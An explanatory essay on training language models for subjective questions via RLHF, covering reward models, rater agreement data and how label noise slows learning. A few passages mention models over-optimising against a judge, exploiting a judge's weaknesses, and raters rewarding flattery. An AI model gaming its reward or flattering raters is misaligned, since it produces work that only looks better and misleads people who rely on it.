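# Can language models improve on subjective questions, and is noisy human judgement what holds them back?

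## What is a subjective question, and how is a language model trained on one?

A subjective question has better and worse answers, but no accepted ground truth or method for checking them. Examples include which of two essays reads better and whether a philosophical objection succeeds. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, constantly get such questions, and developers use human judgements to train and test them on their answers. Verifiable tasks, such as doing a sum or writing a computer program that comes with tests, have results that anyone can check quickly and accurately. Language models have improved very fast on verifiable tasks, but researchers disagree about whether the same can happen on subjective questions, and about how much of the difficulty comes from inconsistent human judgements.

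### Taste, expert judgement and delayed answers

Some subjective questions are close to pure taste. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one by GPT-4o, and asks which is better. One poem is in neat rhyming couplets. The other rhymes loosely and plays on the goldfish's three-second memory. Readers will choose based on whether they prefer tidy verse or the joke, and it is hard to think of a fact that would show either choice to be wrong.

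Other questions call for expertise, but even the experts have no realistically accessible ground truth and no widely accepted method. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call such questions "conceptual" if people can still make progress on them by argument. In their example, Alice defends utilitarianism, roughly the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Bob could object that our intuitions in trolley cases (may you kill one person to save five?) depend on more than consequences, or that the theory breaks down when utilities are infinite. A reader can say a lot about these objections without knowing whether utilitarianism is true. The trolley objection is more central but will always rely on intuition. The infinity objection is easier to make watertight, but it becomes nearly irrelevant if Alice has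 limited her claim to finite cases.

One item in their dataset shows that a question in moral philosophy can have plainly better and worse answers. It concerns a short argument meant to derive an "ought" from an "is": that Bertie ought to marry Madeline is one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought", which is a mistake because that premise only describes what somebody believes. Another critique correctly places the "ought" in the second premise, because calling all her beliefs true means endorsing her moral ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, three raters gave the first critique 0, 0 and 0.05 overall, and the second 0.95, 1 and 1. The item is unusually clear-cut and the raters built the dataset together, so it does not show how often experts agree.

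The essay *AI working within norms, AI working on norms* makes the same point about free will. Philosophers may never settle whether we have it, but most people can tell a careful argument for it from a lazy one. To explain why the debate stays open, the essay borrows the philosopher David Chalmers's view that any philosophical argument rests on premises a reasonable person could deny.

Some judgements can be checked only later. It is hard to tell in isolation whether a research idea is good, but, as *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* points out, benchmark results eventually show whether an idea for making AI systems more capable was a good one. Until then, someone has to guess. For *TASTE*, a benchmark of research judgement, Baig, Joren and Benton asked experienced AI safety researchers to score proposals for experiments, then tested whether models could predict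 which proposal a researcher preferred. The test treats a researcher's confident preference as the correct answer, because nobody had the results of the experiments. Some research may never produce a usable result. For example, nobody can safely deploy a misaligned superintelligence to find out whether a plan for controlling it works, so experts still have to judge the plan.

These differences affect what could help. For example, waiting helps with a research idea but not a poem. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify to dividing all birds into ravens and non-ravens.

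A rougher division, between "crisp" and "fuzzy" tasks, is still the common one. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, which makes Claude, published a post on it in November 2024 on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. A crisp task has a clear standard of success. In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he described fuzzy tasks as somewhat ambiguous ones that might not have a single correct answer. He also assumed that the truth about them exists and that supervisors usually see only proxies for it. That assumption is natural for a research idea, fairly plausible for an objection to utilitarianism, and doubtful for the goldfish.

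### From comparisons to a reward

The standard way to train a model on subjective questions is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts with a person reading a prompt and two answers and picking the better answer. These recorded choices are called preference data. Developers collect them instead of asking people to write answers because, as Lambert notes, people can reliably pick the better of two answers even when they couldn't have written it.

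The next step turns choices into scores, with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give answer A a score rA and answer B a score rB. Then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB))).

A wins half of the comparisons when the scores are equal, about 73% when its score is 1 higher, and about 95% when it is 3 higher. These rates depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change them.

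This formula already allows for noise in human judgement. It can be derived by assuming that a rater perceives each answer's true value plus random noise from a particular distribution, and picks the answer with the higher total. The gaps between scores then measure differences in quality relative to the size of the noise. If the noise doubled, every gap would halve, even though the answers were exactly as good as before.

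The formula also makes two assumptions that cause problems later. The first is that each answer can be given a single number, which rules out cyclic preferences. If A beats B in 60% of comparisons and B beats C in 60%, then A must beat C in about 69%. Lambert objects that real preferences have many dimensions, shift with framing, and can be cyclic when the choice is complex. The second assumption is that a split vote means the same thing whatever causes it. If A wins 75% of the time, every rater might waver and pick A three times in four, or three quarters of the raters might always prefer A and the rest always prefer B. The fitted gap between the scores is about 1.1 in both cases, so the scores don't show which is true.

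Nobody can collect comparisons for every answer a model might write, so developers train a reward model to predict them. This is usually a language model that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. Training adjusts it so that the Bradley–Terry formula assigns high probability to the choices people made. It can then score answers that no person has read.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This training maximises the expected score, r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y is the answer.

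Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks replaces r(x, y) in the objective with a check that returns 1 if the answer matches the known correct one and 0 if it does not (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025, *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*). For code, the check can be a set of tests. The model usually writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and training reinforces whatever reasoning led to correct answers. This is how developers built "reasoning models" such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. The check may be incomplete, as tests for code often are, but it does not estimate anyone's opinion. According to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), which presents a set of benchmarks for philosophical and strategic argument, models are typically worse where no empirical or mathematical check exists because current training depends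 on plentiful data and reliable feedback.

### The dispute over reasoning models

The sceptical case predates reasoning models. According to a later report in The Decoder, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called RLHF a "vibe check" in August 2024. He contrasted it with the training of AlphaGo, which learned to beat the best human Go players by playing against itself and being rewarded for wins. If AlphaGo had been trained with RLHF, he argued, people would have compared pairs of board positions and said which they liked better, and about 100,000 of these comparisons would have trained a reward model to imitate their impressions. The program would then have learned to reach positions that look good to people, rather than to win. Karpathy also saw no easy replacement for RLHF, because tasks such as summarising an article or telling a joke have no obvious objective reward.

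OpenAI released o1 a few weeks later, and the debate turned to whether its abilities would extend to other kinds of tasks. *The Problem with Reasoners*, an essay from that period, argued that models of this type "do not meaningfully generalize beyond their training". OpenAI had trained o1 on tasks with answers that were easy to check, and on this view the gains would be limited to such tasks. The essay's author had once wondered how to train an agent to write philosophy essays. A teacher's grade could serve as the reward, but the author didn't see how the agent could then surpass the teacher.

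Caleb Biddulph replied in 2025 that developers could get the missing reward from a reward model trained on human preferences, which they had known how to build for years. They could use it to score a reasoning model's answers and reinforce the reasoning behind the good ones. DeepSeek had done this in a later stage of R1's training, when it used fixed rules to reward answers in mathematics, code and logic, and reward models to score answers to general requests.

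Critics accepted that this could help a little, but they worried about over-optimisation, where a model trained hard enough against a judge's opinion produces work that looks better to the judge without being better. One critic asked why, if an internal judge were enough, a person could not become a master tactician by imagining battles. Biddulph thought fiction was a fairer comparison. Someone who can tell good stories from bad ones, but has never written any, would probably improve over a year of private practice. I think the disagreement turns mainly on how well the judge can assess unfamiliar work. A novice may judge their own early drafts well but misjudge writing that somebody has tuned to please them.

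Bhaskar and colleagues tested Biddulph's suggestion directly. They trained small open models from the Llama and Qwen families to reason at length before answering about 7,500 real user requests, and rewarded the answers using an ordinary preference-based reward model. For comparison, they also trained a version of each model in the same way but without the reasoning. The instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters averaged 18.5 on three chat benchmarks before reinforcement learning. Training against the reward model raised its average to 35.8 without reasoning and 44.0 with reasoning. Gains in creative writing were smaller and less consistent, and in one of the Llama pairs the model that reasoned wrote worse than the one that didn't.

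The same experiments support part of the sceptical essay. Models that other groups had trained to reason about mathematics did poorly on chat and creative writing, 10 to 25 points behind on average. Their reasoning skill did not transfer to these tasks by itself, but training with a reward model could teach reasoning on tasks where answers could not be checked. The experiments cannot settle Karpathy's complaint, because language models graded the chat benchmarks, and an answer that only looks good may score well with both the grader and the reward model.

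Some subjective tasks are harder than everyday requests. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reported that his team had worked on hard fuzzy tasks for a good part of 2025 and made little progress. His best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which they had labels do not benefit from reasoning. In August 2026, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* described a model that had learned from expert scores to rate philosophical critiques. The paper still left using such a judge as a training reward to future work, and described the expected difficulty as exploitation of the judge's weaknesses.

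### What goes into a judgement

Both sides of this dispute are making claims about what a human judgement contains. A simple model separates four parts:

judgement = quality + shared error + the rater's own taste + random noise.

When a rater scores Bob's trolley objection, quality is how good the objection really is. Shared error is a mistake that many raters make in the same direction, such as giving too much credit to confident prose. The rater's own taste is a stable personal preference. For example, this rater may be tired of trolley problems and mark all of them down. Random noise is the part of the score that would differ on another day, for instance because the rater skipped a line this time.

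Averaging many independent judgements cancels out the noise and reduces personal tastes to the group's average taste, but it doesn't remove the error that raters share. A reward model trained on unlimited comparisons from the same kind of rater would therefore learn a single score that combines quality, shared error and average taste, and reinforcement learning would train the language model towards all three.

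The four parts of the model are less distinct than the formula suggests. If every rater loves rhyme, that could be shared error or part of what makes a poem good, depending on what one set out to measure. Raters may also have no opinion to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite sixty years of survey research in which people answer questions on which they hold no view, or form a view on the spot from whatever comes to mind. In the model, an answer with no view behind it is nearly all noise. Raters may also read the question differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, their disagreement looks like a difference in taste, although better instructions might remove it. Inconsistent answers need not be random, either. In two datasets of human feedback, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency leaned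 in particular directions.

The claim to be tested is that the quality term exists even for questions without a checkable answer, but is small compared with the other terms, especially the noise. In *Scaling autonomously*, a personal research note, anruigu (2026) makes a similar claim that truly non-verifiable problems are rare, and that most are only hard to verify because the available proxies are subjective or noisy. If that is right, the remedy is largely to collect more judgements and to make them more carefully. The rival view is that the main problem is error that judges share. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) includes such error in its definition of a fuzzy task, which is one that lacks clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If the rival view is right, more judgements of the same kind would only make people more confident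 in the wrong score.

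## How noisy are human judgements of quality?

The simplest way to measure noise is to show two people the same pairs of answers and count how often they prefer the same one. People choosing at random would agree half the time, so the agreement rate should be judged by how far it exceeds 50%.

### How often raters agree

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI used a screening test to select the contractors whose choices trained the model, and they agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group from the same vendors, who hadn't taken the test, agreed 77.3% of the time.

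Experts with plenty of time do not obviously do better. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional work, people from the relevant occupation compared finished documents, spreadsheets and slides. They spent nearly two hours on average assessing a piece of work for the first time, and agreed 71% of the time. Experts can agree almost completely when a question leaves little room for opinion, so they are not simply careless. *MKA* (2026), another test on professional tasks, kept only factual, quantitative and structural criteria for one comparison, and asked three experts whether a piece of work met each criterion. Pairs of experts gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time.

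Agreement is lower still when scientists judge research. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, used public reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences and found that independent reviewers ranked two papers the same way 61% of the time. Carpenter and Corvillón (2026), in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, studied proposals for observing time on a large radio telescope in Chile. Two reviewers who had read the same two proposals ranked them the same way 56–57% of the time. Experience made almost no difference, as the rate stayed between 55.7% and 56.9% for every combination of career stages, from students to senior astronomers. The AI safety researchers who scored proposals for TASTE started out agreeing 53% of the time.

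These rates also depend on which pairs people see. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI paper, the researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same model. They agreed about 80% of the time when a weaker model wrote one summary and a person wrote the other. A developer can therefore raise the agreement rate just by picking easier pairs.

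Discussion also raises agreement. The OpenAI researchers reached about 95% agreement on comparisons they had discussed, and ALMA's panels went from 56–57% agreement to 63–71% after meeting. The panels had already dropped roughly the weakest 30% of proposals, which should have made the rest harder to tell apart. But reviewers' judgements are no longer independent after they talk, and the numbers don't show whether they corrected mistakes or gave way to a confident colleague.

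### What an agreement rate implies

An agreement rate is lower than most people would expect from the accuracy of the raters. Suppose that one answer really is better, and that each rater picks it with probability q, independently of the others. Two raters agree if both are right, which has probability q², or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − q)². The agreement rate is therefore

a = q² + (1 − q)².

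Now write q as ½ + d, where d is a rater's advantage over a coin toss. The equation simplifies to a = ½ + 2d², and solving it for q gives

q = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

At InstructGPT's agreement rate of 0.73, the square root is about 0.68 and q is about 0.84. At TASTE's rate of 0.53, the square root is about 0.24 and q is about 0.62. So two people who agree only slightly more often than chance could each be right 62% of the time. This happens because agreement depends on the square of d, which is much smaller than d when d is small.

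| What people judged | Agreement | Implied q |
|---|---|---|
| Factual criteria for professional work (*MKA*) | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| Chatbot answers (InstructGPT) | 73% | 0.84 |
| Conference papers (Bao and colleagues) | 61% | 0.73 |
| Telescope proposals, before discussion (Carpenter and Corvillón) | 56–57% | 0.67–0.69 |
| Proposals for AI safety experiments (TASTE) | 53% | 0.62 |

The summarisation paper allows a rough check of the formula. Its labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time, and with the researchers 72% of the time, which implies a q of about 0.83 for both groups. A majority of three labellers should then be right about 92% of the time and agree with a researcher about 78% of the time, close to the measured 77%. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the agreement rates have margins of error of 2 to 4 points, and because the result would be the same if labellers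 and researchers shared a mistaken idea of what makes a good summary.

The most serious problem with the formula is that it assumes raters make their mistakes independently. The equation also has a second solution, because raters who picked the worse answer 84% of the time would agree at the same rate of 0.73, so agreement alone can't distinguish the two groups. Real raters do overlook some of the same errors. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) analysed choices that users had made on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. It estimated that, between otherwise equal answers, one with fewer severe errors won about 63% of the time and one with fewer minor errors won 49%. If most users overlook the same minor error, they will agree with one another and be wrong. GPT-4-Turbo identified the errors, so its mistakes affect these estimates.

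The formula also assumes that every pair is equally difficult. Imagine instead that 46% of pairs are so easy that everyone gets them right, and that people toss a coin on the other 54%. Agreement is again 0.46 + 0.27 = 0.73, but the average rater is right 73% of the time, not 84%. The formula always errs in this direction when difficulty varies, so its q is an upper estimate. It matters for the remedy as well, because extra votes would add nothing on the coin-toss pairs. (If the answers in those pairs are equally good, nothing is lost.)

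Finally, there may be no shared truth for people to agree on. If 84% of people always prefer concise answers and 16% always prefer detailed ones, two random people will agree 73% of the time even with no noise in their judgements. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) proposes a statistical model that separates the ratings a person would stand by from the ones they give by mistake. It also shows how a forced choice mixes the two when an item has more than one reasonable reading.

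### What people disagree about

To find out which of these explanations applies, someone has to ask the raters for their reasons. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) did this in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* for HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset from Anthropic in which people chose the more helpful or more harmless of two answers. They first compared the original choices with eight reward models that other groups had trained. For over 25% of the choices, at most three of the eight models agreed with the person. This figure measures disagreement between people and models, which have biases of their own, not disagreement among people.

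The second half of the study is more informative. Three new annotators each judged 160 of the comparisons and explained their reasoning, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as extra options. From these notes, Yeh and colleagues identified six sources of unreliability:

- the original rater made a plain mistake;
- the question was highly subjective, such as a request for travel tips from someone whose tastes nobody knew;
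- raters used different criteria, for example when one answer addressed the question directly and the other asked for more information;
- raters used the same criteria but set the bar at different heights;
- both answers gave harmful advice;
- both answers were wrong or irrelevant.

Plain mistakes accounted for 64% of the cases in which all eight models and most of the new annotators rejected the original rater's choice. In one, a user who was already considering board games for a date asked for other ideas, and the rater preferred the answer that suggested board games. But mistakes explained only 2% of the disagreements among the new annotators, while 37% came from different thresholds, 29% from different criteria and 28% from subjective questions. The sample is small, and the annotators had deliberately loose instructions, which leave more room for differing standards. Still, careful raters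 seem to disagree mostly because they apply different standards, and clearer instructions could remove some of that disagreement.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide unwanted variation in judgements into three parts. Level noise is the difference between judges' average scores, as when one reviewer is generally harsher than another. Pattern noise is the difference in how judges react to particular cases. For example, one reviewer may be harsh about theory and lenient about experiments. Occasion noise is the difference between the same judge's verdicts on the same case at different times. In the terms used here, only occasion noise is clearly random noise, because stable patterns reflect the rater's taste.

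Comparisons remove level noise if the same person judges both items, since a harsh rater is harsh on both. Each ALMA reviewer ranked proposals directly, so differences in harshness can't explain the reviewers' low agreement. Such differences could explain the 61% figure for conference papers, because different people had usually reviewed the two papers being compared.

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice measured the total noise in its decisions by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2021 committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Random decisions with the same acceptance rate would have produced disagreement on 35%. About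 half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other.

Some of these papers were borderline, and the disagreement rate falls to 16% if decisions that a committee had marked as close count as agreement. On 24 papers, however, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite verdicts. In a related survey, even co-authors, who know their papers best, disagreed roughly a third of the time when ranking papers they had written together.

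Both experiments are old, and nobody has repeated them. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) instead used public scores to estimate that two committees at ICLR, a similar conference, would have disagreed 20–25% of the time from 2017 to 2025. It found no robust trend, although submissions grew about 24-fold.

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) models each 2014 score as the sum of a quality common to all the paper's reviewers, an offset for the reviewer's harshness, and the reviewer's particular opinion of the paper. The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Harshness, or level noise, therefore made up about 9% of the total variance, and the common quality (the signal) and the reviewer's particular opinion contributed about equally. That opinion includes both pattern and occasion noise, which can't be separated here because no reviewer scored the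 same paper twice.

The split may overstate how reliable the reviewers are. If their private opinions were independent, averaging three reviewers per committee would cut the variance of those opinions to a third, and the two committees' average scores should have correlated at about 0.75. The measured correlation was 0.55, probably because reviewers of a paper discuss it and move towards one another. As Huang points out about ICLR, this kind of model then counts their convergence as paper quality.

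The part of their scores that reviewers agree on may not measure quality. Cortes and Lawrence found no correlation between reviewers' scores and citations seven years later among 414 accepted papers, though higher scores did go with more citations among rejected papers. Citations are a crude measure of merit, and correlations are harder to find among papers that have all met the same standard. The results fit the view that reviewers are better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones.

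### The 66% limit in HUMAINE

The largest recent study of ordinary users is HUMAINE, run by Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies and sells their judgements to AI developers. Prolific therefore has a commercial interest in concluding that raters deserve closer study. Each HUMAINE participant chooses a topic, talks to two anonymous models at once, and compares them on task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and trust and ethics. The participant also picks an overall winner or calls a tie. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers 51 models, 23,707 people in the UK and US, and 50,769 decisive votes up to June 2026.

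Prolific trained a predictor to guess each vote from features of the conversation, such as length, structure, hedging and flattery, along with quality scores from an LLM judge. It predicted the winner correctly about 66% of the time, and tuning changed its accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

Three more ambitious attempts also failed. An LLM judge that read both conversations side by side, in one version with the rater's own past reasoning, changed accuracy by only about a point. Sorting raters into hidden groups with different preferences did not help. In the third attempt, a language model explained people's choices and turned its explanations into new features, such as whether an answer commits to a recommendation. When Prolific scored these features without revealing who had won, the features made predictions 1.4 points worse. The explanations had sounded convincing only because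 the model had seen the choices before explaining them.

The 66% figure depends partly on which models were compared, so it is not a constant of human judgement. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) explain in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, an earlier paper on HUMAINE, that an algorithm chose the pairs of models whose winner was hardest to predict. This ranks models efficiently, but it fills the data with close comparisons. Prolific found that prediction is easy when there is a clear winner.

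Prolific also offers supporting evidence that doesn't hold up well. A single factor explains 65% of the variance in people's five ratings, and Prolific thinks the match with 66% is probably no coincidence. But the 65% measures how closely a person's five ratings go together, while the 66% measures how often a predictor is right, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Someone who tossed a coin to pick the winner and then filled in the other ratings to match would produce a very strong single factor, yet their choices would be impossible to predict better than chance.

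The study did find stable differences in how people reach a verdict. In about 42% of votes, the rater preferred the overall winner on nearly every quality. In 41%, one or two qualities decided the vote and the rest were tied. In the remaining 17%, the rater picked a winner despite rating it worse on at least one quality. These three groups divide into finer styles, and people who had used one of those styles were 2.7 times as likely as chance to use it again, even with other models and topics. A rater's history also helped predict whether they would call a tie, but not which model they would choose.

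According to Prolific, age, country, education and ethnicity together explain about 1% of the differences in how individuals judge. This figure comes from a loose measure, the amount people wrote in optional comments, but the link between demographics and judging style was similarly weak. Small differences can still add up over thousands of votes. In the earlier data on 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average.

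The other 34% could be noise, or it could be stable preferences that no predictor has learned to detect. Prolific says it can't tell which, because it has not yet asked the same people to judge the same conversations again. It also can't use agreement between raters, since each participant judged their own conversations. Even consistent votes would not always reflect quality, because the study found that people sometimes vote for flattery.

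### When the same person judges twice

Only small studies have tested whether people repeat their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked in the past. One answer in each pair drew on personal details about them. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Some of the changes were to "about the same" rather than to the other answer.

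Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. The students compared the answers in each pair directly and, at another time, rated each answer separately from 1 to 5. When two students compared the same pair directly, with "no preference" as an option, they gave the same verdict 59% of the time. A student's direct comparison matched the same student's separate ratings 60% of the time. The difference is clearer in outright reversals, since students contradicted one another on 19% of pairs and themselves on 12%. If stable taste caused most disagreement, people would contradict themselves much less often. But part of the 12% may come from the change of format rather than the passage of time.

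People can probably judge similarity more consistently than quality. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate the similarity of pairs of answers on a five-point scale. It repeated some pairs after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order, and reports that each person's ratings stayed highly stable.

The 68% repeat rate gives a rough idea of how much of HUMAINE's 34% could be occasion noise. The agreement formula, applied to one person on two occasions, implies that people choose the answer they stably prefer about 80% of the time. Even a perfect model of their preferences would then predict about 80% of single votes, compared with the 66% that Prolific achieved. On these numbers, about 20 of the 34 points would be noise, and the other 14 would be preferences that nobody has managed to predict. But with only 75 comparisons, the true repeat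 rate could easily be anywhere from 57% to 79%, which puts the limit for a perfect model between 69% and 88%. Prolific's predictor is already almost as good as it can get if the limit is near 69%, but if it is near 88%, most of what the predictor misses is real preference.

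## How much does random noise slow learning?

Averaging reduces random noise at a known rate, so we can calculate how much human disagreement would slow learning if all of it were random. It would slow learning modestly for chatbot answers and severely for research proposals.

### What a noisy label is worth

Suppose that answer A would beat answer B with probability p if raters never slipped, and that a random slip reverses each recorded choice with probability f. A then wins with probability

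p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f = ½ + (1 − 2f)(p − ½).

If slips reverse a fraction f of choices, A's lead over 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2f, so A stays ahead as long as f is below one half. Gaps between scores fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula also shrink, but the order of the scores stays the same. If slips reverse 30% of choices, a true gap of 3 between two answers comes out as about 0.76, and a true gap of 1 as about 0.37.

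A reward model often only needs to rank answers correctly. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that it will then pick the same best answer from a set, however much it distorts the gaps between them. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that, with unlimited data, certain neural networks still approach the best possible accuracy if random noise affects less than (K − 1)/K of the labels, where K is the number of categories. With two categories, the limit is one half.

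But data is always limited. Suppose a learner has to find out whether concise answers tend to be better, and the more concise answer is in fact better in 60% of pairs. Raters who are right 84% of the time choose it in 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 56.8% of pairs. Raters who are right 62% of the time choose it in only 52.4%. Its lead over 50% falls from 10 points to 6.8 or 2.4. Rater error multiplies the original lead by 2q − 1, where q is the chance that a rater is right.

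The sampling error in a percentage falls with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a lead half as large takes four times as many. In general, the number needed is proportional to 1/(2q − 1)². For the lead to be twice the typical sampling error, the learner needs about 100 perfect labels, 220 labels at q = 0.84, or 1,700 at q = 0.62.

The agreement formula gives (2q − 1)² = 2a − 1, where a is the rate at which two raters agree. Noise therefore slows learning by a factor of 1/(2a − 1), which depends only on a.

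| What people judged | Agreement | Labels needed per perfect label | Votes on one pair for a 90% correct majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers (InstructGPT) | 73% | 2 | 3 |
| Conference papers | 61% | 5 | 7 |
| Telescope proposals, before discussion | 56–57% | 7–8 | 11–13 |
| Proposals for AI safety experiments (TASTE) | 53% | 17 | 27 |

These figures, like the agreement formula, assume that every pair is equally hard. In the earlier example of 73% agreement, with 46% easy pairs and coin tosses on the rest, a learner that knew which pairs were easy and used only those would need 1/0.46, or about 2.2, times as many labels, which matches the rule. A learner that gave every vote the same weight would need 1/0.46², or about 4.7, times as many. Real pairs vary in difficulty, and Sun and colleagues assume that annotators err more when two answers are close in quality, so the rule is best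 read as a lower limit on the number of labels needed, although mixing up two nearly equal answers does little harm.

### More raters or more pairs?

A developer collecting three votes could get all three on one pair or one on each of three pairs. If a single vote is right with probability q = 0.84, the majority of three votes is right with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q), or 93%. At q = 0.62, the majority is right only 68% of the time.

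For training, one vote on each of three different pairs is usually better than three votes on the same pair. If a perfect label is worth 1, a label with accuracy q is worth (2q − 1)². When a single vote has q = 0.84, the majority label from three votes on one pair is worth 0.74, while three single votes on different pairs are worth 0.46 each, or 1.39 in total. When a single vote has q = 0.62, the majority label is worth 0.12 and the three single votes are worth 0.17 in total. Part of the loss from majority voting comes from treating a 2–1 split like a unanimous vote, and at q = 0.62 a learner that uses the vote counts recovers most of the loss.

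This calculation assumes that new pairs cost nothing to prepare, which is reasonable for chatbot answers but not for research proposals or long reports. Collecting three votes per pair is better when preparing a new pair costs more than about 2.3 votes at q = 0.84, or about 0.7 of a vote at q = 0.62. Repeated judgements are therefore most useful when raters are noisy and pairs are expensive to prepare, and these conditions often occur together.

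Training can tolerate many wrong labels as long as the errors cancel out, but a benchmark with few items needs each label to be reliable. Some items also need repeated judgements to measure how noisy the raters are.

### Earlier experiments with noisy labels

Research on image classifiers has shown that neural networks can learn from extremely noisy labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added up to 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled image of a handwritten digit. With 100 random labels per correct one, about 11 in every 101 labels were right, compared with about 10 if all the labels had been random. Their best network still classified 91% of new digits correctly. With 10 random labels per correct one, a network reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories.

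Their results also fit the square rule. To reach 90% accuracy on digits, a network needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were 10 random labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. The total number of labels needed therefore rose from about 22,000 to 510,000, a factor of 23. The share of reliable labels fell from 1 in 11 to 1 in 51, a factor of 4.6, so under the square rule the total should rise by a factor of 4.6 squared, or about 21.

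The networks also learned when false labels favoured particular wrong digits instead of being spread evenly, but only if the correct label was still the most common.

Reward models behave similarly. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) swapped the preferred and rejected answers in some of the pairs in four public preference datasets. They concluded that reward models are largely unaffected until 30–40% of the labels are flipped. At 30%, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. These percentages understate the loss, because guessing scores 50%. A model that dropped from 70% to 63% would keep 90% of its accuracy but lose about a third of its advantage over guessing.

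Still, the damage is about what the rule for noisy labels predicts. A 30% flip rate makes each label worth (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 of a clean one, so it should hurt as much as discarding 84% of the data, or halving it 2.6 times. On SafeRLHF, the dataset where more data helped most, each doubling had raised accuracy by 2.4–4.7%, which implies a loss of roughly 6–12%. The measured loss was 6–15%. The prediction fits HH-RLHF less well, since one model lost 21% there even though extra data had helped it less. Shen and colleagues also found that the flips pushed the reward models' predicted probabilities towards 50% more than they reversed the predictions, as the formula for p implies.

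Sun and colleagues varied annotation quality on a larger scale, with six noise levels and more than 12,000 training runs. They found that ordinary classifiers, trained only to tell preferred answers from rejected ones, can work as an alternative to Bradley–Terry reward models.

### Noise in a reinforcement learning update

In reinforcement learning, noise enters through the score of each new answer. The basic algorithm takes the direction in the model's weights that would make an answer more likely, multiplies it by the answer's score, and averages over many answers. If the score is quality plus noise, and the noise averages zero for every possible answer, the expected update is the same as with a perfect judge, but actual updates vary more around it.

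For example, suppose the quality of a model's answers has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 1.0. The variances are 0.25 and 1, so quality makes up 0.25/1.25 = 20% of the variance in a single score. Averaging four independent scores for each answer reduces the noise variance to 0.25, so quality makes up 50% of the variance in the average.

Averaging four scores per answer saves money only if generating an answer costs more than scoring it once, which is plausible for long reports and unlikely for short replies. To make an update about as precise as a perfect judge would, a developer needs roughly five times as many answers with one score each, or twice as many with four scores each. The first option takes five scores for every answer a perfect judge would have scored, and the second takes eight. The four scores must also be independent, because four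 scores from a model that repeats the same mistake are no more useful than one.

Most recent work on reasoning models also normalises the scores. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is called the answer's advantage.

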